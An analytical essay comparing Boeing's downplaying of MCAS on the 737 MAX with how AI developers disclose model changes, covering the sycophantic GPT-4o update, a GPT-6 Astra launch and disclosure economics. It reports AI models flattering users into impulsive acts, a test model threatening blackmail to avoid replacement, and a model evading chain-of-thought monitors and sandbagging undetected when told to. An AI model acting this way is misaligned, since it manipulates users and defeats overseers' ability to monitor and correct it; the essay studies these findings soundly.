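# Concealing and Advertising Novelty: Product Incentives in Aviation and AI

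## What counts as a new product, and who is told

Boeing presented new flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner as an addition to an older function. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and told users little about how the model's behaviour had changed.

Boeing and OpenAI each released a revised product under a familiar name, and each revision mattered more than the people using it had reason to expect. Boeing's software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the plane's nose down without a pilot command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.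 OpenAI's update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

The two harms differ greatly in size, but the cases are worth comparing because of the incentives behind them. An aircraft maker can save a great deal of money if a changed aircraft counts as an old one. AI developers, by contrast, have a reputation for heavily promoting what a new model can do while saying little about changes in its behavior and safety. If that reputation is accurate, a disclosure rule written with Boeing in mind might do little good when applied to an AI developer.

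### Capability, behaviour and safety

"New" is too broad a term for this comparison because it can refer to different kinds of change. A *capability change* is a change in what a product can do, such as lower fuel burn or a higher test score. A *behaviour change* is a change in how a product acts when customers use it, rather than in testing, whether or not it can do more. This includes changes to functions that rarely activate. A *safety change* is a change in the likelihood or severity of harm, or in the safeguards against it. A single change can belong to all three categories.

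Legally, the 737 MAX was an old aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, and it was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that dated from 1967. But its capability was new. Airbus was developing a more fuel-efficient rival, so Boeing fitted larger, more efficient engines. Because the old 737 sits low to the ground, engineers had to mount these engines higher and further forward. That changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The change in capability had led to a change in behaviour, which also affected safety because MCAS took its readings from one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

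By contrast, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour a lot. The model kept its name, and OpenAI describes the release as one of a series of updates aimed at personality and helpfulness. Capability may also have improved a little, since the intended improvements included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI itself linked the model's new manner to safety, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

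The line between behaviour and safety is blurry here, because flattery that is otherwise a matter of tone becomes a safety problem when the person receiving it is in a crisis. But how a problem was labelled mattered in practice at OpenAI, where a bad result on certain safety tests could block a launch and a complaint about personality ordinarily did not. The company has since said that it will treat personality and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

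### Who hears about a change

An *audience* is a group that receives its own account of a product. Four matter here: buyers, regulators, operators or users, and investors.

Buyers use news of a change to decide what to pay for a product and to estimate what else they will have to spend. Southwest Airlines accounted for such expenses in its 2011 contract with Boeing, which required Boeing to pay it $1 million for every MAX delivered if its pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calculated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, including payments for aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy. Simulator time was both expensive and scarce, and in January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots.

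Regulators use information about what is new in a product to decide how closely to examine the design and how much training to require. Pilots need it to recognise what the aircraft is doing when part of it moves without their input. Chatbot users need it to judge how far to trust an answer. OpenAI admitted that it had only recently recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

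Investors price a company's shares using what they are told. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with making misleading public statements after the crashes. The SEC (2022) announced that Boeing would pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle. According to the extract that NYU Law publishes, the Boeing order concerns statements to investors in November 2018 and April 2019 and is based on a failure to take reasonable care. MCAS was already under suspicion by then, so the order does not show what investors were told when Boeing was first selling the aircraft.

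Buyers and users overlap differently in aviation and AI. An airline buys the aircraft, and its pilots fly it. A ChatGPT subscriber is both buyer and user, but when a business builds its own service on another company's model, the business pays for the model and other people use it.

Whether a company hid something can also depend on the audience. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators or some airlines. But in March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed.

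### Concealing, downplaying, not knowing and advertising

*Concealing* means hiding the existence of a change from an audience that would act on it. *Downplaying* means disclosing a change but making it seem smaller or more familiar than it is. A seller can conceal or downplay only a change it knows about. *Advertising* means drawing an audience's attention to a change, or to the lack of one, to win its business.

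Boeing's description of MCAS to outsiders is a case of downplaying. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer, and to use the name MCAS only internally. The committee's staff concede that the description was technically accurate. Downplaying is hard to police because every sentence in it can be true, so Boeing's denial that it hid MCAS and the charge that it downplayed MCAS can both be correct.

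One example of concealment concerns a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never shared this with the FAA, its airline customers or their pilots. They might have known that MCAS existed, but they lacked evidence of how badly this safety change could fail.

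A company can go from not knowing about a problem to concealing it without any visible change. The MAX was supposed to have a standard cockpit alert that lit up when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In July 2015, a supplier's software fix made the alert depend on an optional display. Boeing tested the software that month and missed the problem. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had the display, and the alert did not work on the rest.

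In August 2017 Boeing traced the fault and reported it to the supplier. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and put off the repair until 2020. Boeing had not known about the fault before that August, but its silence afterwards was concealment. Boeing says that the lack of a working alert did not make the aircraft less safe, and that senior leaders learned of the fault only after the first crash. That may be true, but company engineers and pilots reviewed the fault in 2017, and the engineers wrote it up, so it is hard to say the company didn't know.

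OpenAI's update is a similar borderline case. The company's tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers on its staff reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched anyway. It did not know what it was releasing, although these reports had given it a reason to investigate further. It made no announcement because it expected the update to be subtle.

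A seller can advertise a product as new or as much the same as the last one. In July 2014, Boeing promised in a press release that pilots qualified on the previous 737 would need no simulator course for the MAX. The FAA did not reach even a provisional decision on the matter until two years later. An AI developer advertises novelty when it opens a launch announcement with a record test score. Neither kind of advertising shows that a seller is candid in general, since a seller can advertise one change and downplay another on the same page.

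### How pilots learn a variant

A manufacturer that revises an approved aircraft can ask the regulator to amend the existing type certificate, which is the formal approval of the design. The revised aircraft is then called a variant. Pilots of large or jet aircraft need a type rating, a permanent endorsement on their licence for that type. A pilot qualified on one variant needs *differences training* before flying another. The five levels below come from the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), guidance that replaced a 2013 edition.

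| Level | Training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a manual revision or a bulletin | None at the time |
| B | Computer-based instruction, a lecture or an audiovisual presentation | A check on the task or system, for example an oral or written test |
| C | A device that reproduces particular systems | A check on particular systems or manoeuvres, in a suitable device |
| D | A device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A check on the differences, in a realistic flight scenario |
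| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Normally a full proficiency check |

The manufacturer proposes a training level and names a base aircraft for comparison. A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff then decides. Depending on the level sought, the board may compare how the two aircraft handle, or test whether the proposed course prepares pilots adequately. Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating. Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B, which would let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it without simulator training.

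### How developers change a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gains most of its general ability in pre-training, when it learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. *Post-training* then shapes how it responds. OpenAI says it first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval.

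The relative weights of the reward signals used in training shape a model's behaviour, so a developer can alter a model's manner by adjusting those weights without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training. OpenAI's first fix, made late on a Sunday night, was an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

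Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on stored sets of test questions, has experts talk to it, checks it for safety and tries it on a small number of users. For big launches, it also publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The April update to GPT-4o got only release notes, which the company later admitted were not detailed enough. A *disclosure trigger* is the test that decides whether a change is new enough to require a report or review. The FAA applies the trigger for pilot training, working from a manufacturer's proposal, while OpenAI decided for itself whether the GPT-4o update was a big launch.

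### The argument

The case for treating the two industries differently has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Aircraft makers gain by seeming unchanged.
2. AI developers gain by seeming more capable, but not by drawing attention to behaviour and safety changes.
3. Sellers disclose what pays.
4. So remedies built for aircraft makers may miss what AI developers leave out.

The claim about aircraft makers is worded too broadly. Boeing gained from sameness in certification and pilot training, but it did not want its aircraft to seem unchanged in fuel burn. The claim about AI developers combines two statements, and one could be true without the other, because a developer might well profit from announcing that its model has become safer or less sycophantic. "Sellers disclose what pays" is a general claim about markets, and it has to account for buyers who notice when a seller is silent and assume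 the worst.

A rule requiring sellers to admit that a product is new would force a maker that calls its software an old function to disclose something it would rather not. But a developer that has already announced a new model could comply by repeating its own advertisement, and its users would still not know how the model's behaviour had changed.

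## AI releases: what developers publicise and what they leave out

The argument's second premise is only partly supported. There is good evidence that AI developers gain by seeming more capable, but they also readily promote safety improvements.

### Why seeming new pays

An airline that buys a new type of aircraft may also have to pay to train its pilots. Most chatbot users need no licence or training, so a new model costs them little beyond the subscription. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 and included it in existing ChatGPT subscriptions. A business that builds on OpenAI's models must check that its own product still works with a new model, but it usually does not need a regulator's approval to switch.

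OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows what the company thinks these customers want to hear. It includes endorsements from the legal software firm Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street, among others. Harvey's head of applied research calls Astra a significant improvement in complex legal work over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jane Street's representative praises Astra's code for needing less reworking.

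Some customers prefer a model that stays the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI offered its GPT-4.1 models to programmers who wanted a more stable model than the version of GPT-4o that changed with every ChatGPT update. But OpenAI could sell these customers an older or less frequently updated model alongside the new one, so it had no need to present the new one as old.

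The incentives from investors and recruits are harder to document. An investor in an AI developer is paying in large part for future models, and a record score is some evidence of how good they will be. A researcher choosing an employer may take the same score as a sign of where the best work is being done. Both effects are plausible, but their size is hard to estimate.

Public leaderboards add to the reward. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the best-known independent evaluators mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) described a March 2025 update that OpenAI announced in a single Twitter post with four bullet points, one of which was "Fewer emojis". The model rose to second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and Willison took the ranking as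 proof that the update was worth knowing about. There was no comparable ranking for models that became less flattering.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) argue in *AI Transparency Atlas* that thorough documentation needs dedicated staff and can reveal training methods to competitors, so companies in a hurry give it lower priority. They offer this explanation without measuring it, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

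### The ARC-AGI-3 score

In the second paragraph of the Astra launch post, OpenAI claims the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, meaning that the test can measure almost no further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve every game.

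A language model needs a harness to play an ARC-AGI-3 game. The harness is software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the history it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense a long history into a summary.

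| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts, made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's set-up than with maximum effort in the standard one.

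OpenAI has a reasonable case for using its own set-up, which it made five weeks before the launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. ChatGPT does neither. A customer who wants to know how well Astra will perform in OpenAI's products learns more from the 99.9% score than from the 62.7% score.

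The launch post's results table lists Astra's 99.9%, achieved with OpenAI's own harness, beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web found that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The remaining 37 points came from changing the set-up. OpenAI knew how much this could matter, because its July experiment had raised Sol's own score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the publicly available games. Sol would presumably have scored well above 7.8% if OpenAI had used its own harness for both models.

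OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, explaining that it "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Each figure is accurate, but the arrangement makes the change look bigger than it was, which is close to the reverse of what Boeing did with MCAS. Many readers and some reporters never reached the footnote. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

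Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the press briefing. He said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

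The same launch post includes results that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. Astra scored 61.2 on a general intelligence index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also trailed that model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions, by 57.2% to 65.0%. These figures appear in tables at the end of the post, which opens by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model.

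### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had posted about it on the Friday. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduces his message, in which he claimed that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI published no new test scores, saying the improvements were hard to quantify.

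OpenAI also published a release note, which BGR quotes. It began with improvements in two capabilities, saving memories and solving scientific and mathematical problems. It then mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Nothing in the note would have prepared users for a model that endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI's statement is best read as an admission that it never properly explained the update.

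OpenAI blames the model's flattery on several changes acting together. The new training signal from users' clicks probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI also found cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

The model's training had already rewarded it for winning users' approval, which helps explain the favourable trial with users. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group and compares the group's reactions with those of people using the old version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on such a test of approval because it flattered users, and OpenAI has accepted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

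The expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it was wrong to trust its measurements over their impressions.

The Decoder reported on the Saturday that Altman had admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and had promised a fix. By OpenAI's account, it was clear by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. The company made a first fix that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promising to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and published a detailed account on 2 May.

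On the day of release, OpenAI knew that it had altered the model's manner and added a training signal based on approval. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. Apparently it found out only after the release, by Sunday, that this update had made the model markedly worse.

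In its 25 April release note, OpenAI could therefore have mentioned the new signal, the testers' doubts and the lack of any test for sycophancy, but it could not have warned that the model had become sycophantic. So "concealing" is a poor word for the episode. OpenAI left out reasons for doubt that it knew about, and it described a behaviour change as small without having measured sycophancy.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. Outsiders could see the model's behaviour, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements, but they could not see how OpenAI decided to launch it. By contrast, congressional staff reconstructed Boeing's decisions from the company's internal records. OpenAI deserves credit for describing its own mistake candidly, but readers have to take its word for what its staff knew.

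OpenAI promised afterwards to tell users about updates even if they seemed subtle, and to explain known limitations. Its *Model Release Notes* show a mixed record. The entry for a June 2025 voice update listed faults, including stray sounds that resembled advertisements or background music. Later notes describe small changes in manner, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe".

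OpenAI disclosed other changes late. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes record the withdrawal but not the release. On 10 January 2026 the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on two of its settings, and accidentally reduced a third, which users choose for more extended reasoning. These changes appear in an entry dated 4 February, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake. The company now reports many behaviour changes, usually in a few sentences and without measurements.

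### What an empty cell shows

Stanford HAI checked whether seven well-known models had published results on nine common tests of capability and nine tests of responsible AI, which covers matters such as bias, security and truthfulness. The ticks in its two tables add up to 36 published results out of a possible 63 for capability, and five out of 63 for responsible AI. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests.

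An empty cell means only that the developer did not publish a result on that test, so outsiders cannot compare the model with others on that measure. Stanford HAI points out that the developer may still have checked for the problem. Developers run their own evaluations, hire people to attack their models and test whether the models follow instructions properly. They may also have run the named test without publishing the result, or decided that the test was out of date.

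The choice of tests also affects the gap. Developers had already adopted the nine capability tests as a common standard, so they could be expected to report them. Responsible AI has no equivalent standard, and some of its subjects are hard to standardise. For example, a measure of fairness that suits hiring software may be useless for medical diagnosis. A different list of safety tests might have produced more ticks, but only a very different list would have closed a gap of 36 to five.

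Another reason for the gap may be that good safety scores do little to set a product apart. On HELM Safety, a shared set of tests covering risks such as social bias and harassment, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Similar scores do not mean that the models are equally safe, since on another benchmark, AILuminate, nearly every system did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards.

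OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes many safety figures but gives outsiders little way to compare the model with those of other companies. Its alignment table, which covers whether the model does what people intend, has six measures. Astra beat Sol on all five for which OpenAI gave both models' scores. On one internal test, for example, Astra made misleading claims about its own abilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Sol. But OpenAI gave scores for other companies' models on only one of the six measures, and it labels most of the measures as internal, so outsiders have no easy way to check the reported improvement.

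### Is transparency falling?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average was 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, although the three years are not directly comparable.

The researchers rewrote the list of required information for 2025, adding items on how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14. The 2024 average had also benefited from a change in method, which let companies submit new information directly to the researchers. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

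A comparison of the same companies still shows a decline. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. The new list may account for some of this, though it is hard to say how much. At least one company clearly disclosed less on the same item. AI21 Labs revealed in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model, but did not do so a year later.

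The index supports the second premise less strongly than its headline suggests, because the worst gaps concern training data, computing and the effects of models after release. Few of its categories directly address whether a company explains how a new version behaves differently from the old one. Companies scored only modestly higher on capabilities than on risks. In the breakdown that Stanford HAI reprints, they satisfied on average 40% of the requirements on capabilities, 32% on risks and 37% on steps taken to reduce those risks.

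The order is reversed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that matter most here. Each satisfied 25% of the requirements on capabilities, 60% on risks and 80% on risk reduction. This seems at odds with the AI Index's empty cells because the two studies counted different things. The AI Index recorded whether a company had published a score on a named test, while the Transparency Index required enough detail for outsiders to judge the evidence. Many capability claims fail that standard, so AI developers can publicise capabilities heavily without being especially open about them. Wan and colleagues found, for instance, that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

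The type of customer a company serves appears to affect how much it discloses. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these larger companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no reward for a very high one. Business buyers may well demand documents that ChatGPT subscribers would not read, but the study did not test that explanation.

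Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and recorded whether each card covered 11 subjects in detail, in passing or not at all. More than 90% covered the model's design, test results and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% covered bias. Only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings. These cards were not for major product launches, so they show what is common among people who publish models, not what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

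For larger releases, the same researchers used a different method. Software searched the web for documents about 50 models, and three language models voted on how complete the documents were. Deception was the largest gap. Each model could earn up to four points for evidence on deceptive behaviour, and together the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, or confident false statements. Big developers scored much higher than the rest, with several at around 80% overall.

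One of those was xAI, which came joint last in the Transparency Index with 14 out of 100. The two studies covered different xAI models, and a newer model might be better documented, but the results probably differ mainly because the scoring criteria did. Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety tests and dangerous uses, while the Transparency Index also scored disclosures about data, labour and computing. A company's position in either ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how points were awarded.

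The *AI Transparency Atlas* states in its introduction that developers rarely update a model's documents after they change its training or safeguards. Of its claims, this is the most relevant to GPT-4o. If this is generally true, behaviour changes would be especially likely to go unrecorded. But the paper gives no rate, and its survey captured documents at one moment. None of these studies followed a set of models through successive updates to see which changes the developers announced.

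### Where developers put bad news

The best-known counterexample is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with a 120-page system card that described a test involving blackmail. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) recounts how testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read internal emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to think about long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair.

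The testers had designed an artificial scenario that left the model to choose between accepting deactivation and manipulating someone. Anthropic launched the model with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Headlines nevertheless said that the model "will scheme". People also complained on social media about "ratting" after a second finding, that the model had reported its users to the authorities in a test, and some argued that the results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

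Goldman feared that other companies would conclude that openness is not worthwhile. Some were already publishing less than critics wanted. Google had released the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and OpenAI had issued none for GPT-4.1. Her article documents a week of bad publicity for Anthropic but contains no evidence that the company lost customers, so the effect of candour on its business is unknown.

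OpenAI's disclosure about Astra suggests that the backlash did not silence everyone. Models like Astra write out their reasoning as they work, and developers use other software to check this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. On launch day, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which meant that one of the company's own safeguards had weakened.

How much a reader learned about it depended on the document. On the same day, OpenAI issued a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), which covers some of the same findings in a different order.

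| Finding about Astra | Launch post | Safety overview |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol | In the introduction, with a figure of 0% against 48% | Third of seven points |
| Reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability | In a section on cybersecurity, after those on coding and science | First point |
| Reasoning is harder to monitor | One paragraph after the favourable alignment results, without a figure | Fifth point, with the main examples |

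The paragraph in the launch post accurately explained that the tests had explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, that the model had more control over its written reasoning on simple tasks, and that it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning needed for complex ones. It did not mention that, according to the safety overview, Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without detection, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI's system card repeats the main finding.

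The alignment table in the launch post has no row for monitorability. Customers comparing the models by the tables alone would have seen Astra do better than Sol on every safety measure for which both had a score. OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely than Sol to misbehave, which, if correct, makes the loss of monitoring less alarming. But evidence that a model is well behaved is harder to trust when the model is better at hiding what it does.

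Journalists found the monitoring result quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed it with reporters at the launch and said that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by examining activity inside the model as well as its written reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) covered the result the following day. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* mentioned that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but omitted that the monitoring tests had told it to do so. Anthropic's fictional scenario had lost its context in much the same way.

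The press therefore still learns of an unfavourable finding buried in a long report, but customers may not, because few of them read 120 pages before using a chatbot. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, thinks the people who need such information are a small minority who follow the technology closely. That is a fair reason to write system cards for specialists, but such a document would not have helped someone whom GPT-4o was encouraging to act on impulse.

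### Danger as publicity

A sceptic might reply that warnings are also advertisements, since calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful and attracts more attention than an ordinary boast. Claude Mythos Preview is open to this suspicion because Anthropic withheld it from general release in 2026 over its hacking ability. Potential customers, investors and rivals learn from such a frightening announcement that Anthropic has built something remarkable.

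It is hard to tell from the announcement alone whether a company wants to prevent attacks or to seem ahead of its competitors, because either motive might lead it to describe the model's abilities and restrict access. Restricting access gives up sales, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it can also make the product more desirable to those waiting for it. The warning could easily serve both purposes, and it could be true whatever the motive.

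OpenAI advertises Astra with a test result that it also cites as evidence of danger. The top of its launch post highlights the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Further down, the same score is part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of danger. A security team looking for flaws in its own systems would buy the model for this dangerous ability. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, and the version on general sale refuses advanced requests such as building a demonstration attack. The company plans to relax those limits for some customers through a programme called Daybreak.

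Warnings about what a model can do for its user, such as finding a security flaw on request, may well help to sell it. This argument is much weaker for warnings about blackmail or hidden reasoning. Both imply some cleverness, which a determined publicist could perhaps promote, but a business has no use for a model that might threaten its engineers or evade its monitors. A developer therefore has much more reason to keep quiet if its model may act against users or has become harder to monitor.

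## When a seller gains by revealing a change

A seller profits from keeping quiet about a fault only if buyers do not hold the silence against it. The argument's third premise, that sellers disclose what is profitable to disclose, therefore depends on how buyers interpret silence. Economists have shown that under certain conditions almost every seller gains by revealing what it knows, even one with a rather poor product.

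### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that any label must be true. If the box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six, so the seller may as well state the true number.

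Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 0.5, and any seller whose quality was above 0.5 would gain by revealing it. The remaining silent products would then average 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product stays silent.

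Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and suggested it could also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If the FAA had taken this attitude to Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, it would have assumed the addition was as large as the description allowed.

In practice, unravelling often fails. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the reasons as one of the main theoretical questions in their field. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association fought a rule to make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If diners had already assumed the worst about restaurants that displayed nothing, most of the association's members would have had little reason to object.

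### Where the assumptions fail

Unravelling requires true claims that anyone can check at no cost. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that this result assumes strong laws against fraud. Some claims are also too vague to check. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, in another of Grossman's examples, but no third party can easily settle whether a product will "make the buyer happy". An airline can measure fuel burn, whereas Altman's claim that an update had improved GPT-4o's personality is much closer to a promise to make the buyer happy. Test scores fall in between. Outsiders can repeat some tests, but the results may depend heavily on the set-up, as they did with ARC-AGI-3.

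Grossman suggests that when quality is hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown. Boeing's promise to pay Southwest was a warranty of this kind, but it covered the need for training, not the behaviour of the software.

Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is holding something back. The FAA knew about MCAS, but it had no way of knowing about the 2012 simulator session. Outsiders can check, as Stanford HAI did, whether an AI developer has published results on well-known tests, but they cannot do this for internal tests they have never heard of.

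Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to read only a few of a seller's results, and finds that the seller will show the best ones. A rational buyer expects this and assumes that the others are no better than the worst result shown. But the results in Milgrom's model are interchangeable, like repeated measurements of the same thing. A customer can learn almost nothing from a coding score about how easily a developer can monitor an AI model's reasoning, so even a sceptical reader of a launch post may have little idea how bad a missing monitoring result is.

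The theory also assumes that buyers agree on what counts as better. *Private disclosure* (De Meza, 1984) shows that an honest monopolist may reveal too little if customers rank products differently. Airlines broadly agree that lower fuel burn is good, but chatbot users disagree about how warm or talkative a model should be. When a developer says nothing about a change in a model's manner, users therefore have no obvious worst case to assume.

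### When disclosure is costly

Now suppose that revealing quality costs the seller an amount c. A seller of quality q is left with q − c if it reveals, and gets the price of a silent product if it does not. Let t be the quality at which the two choices pay equally well. Every seller below t stays silent, so silent products have an average quality of t/2, and that is what buyers pay for them. At the threshold:

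t − c = t/2

t/2 = c

t = 2c

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the lowest 20% of sellers therefore stay silent, and their products all sell for 0.1. A seller of quality 0.15 would net only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though buyers know that silent sellers' products are poor. If the cost reached 0.5, no seller would disclose.

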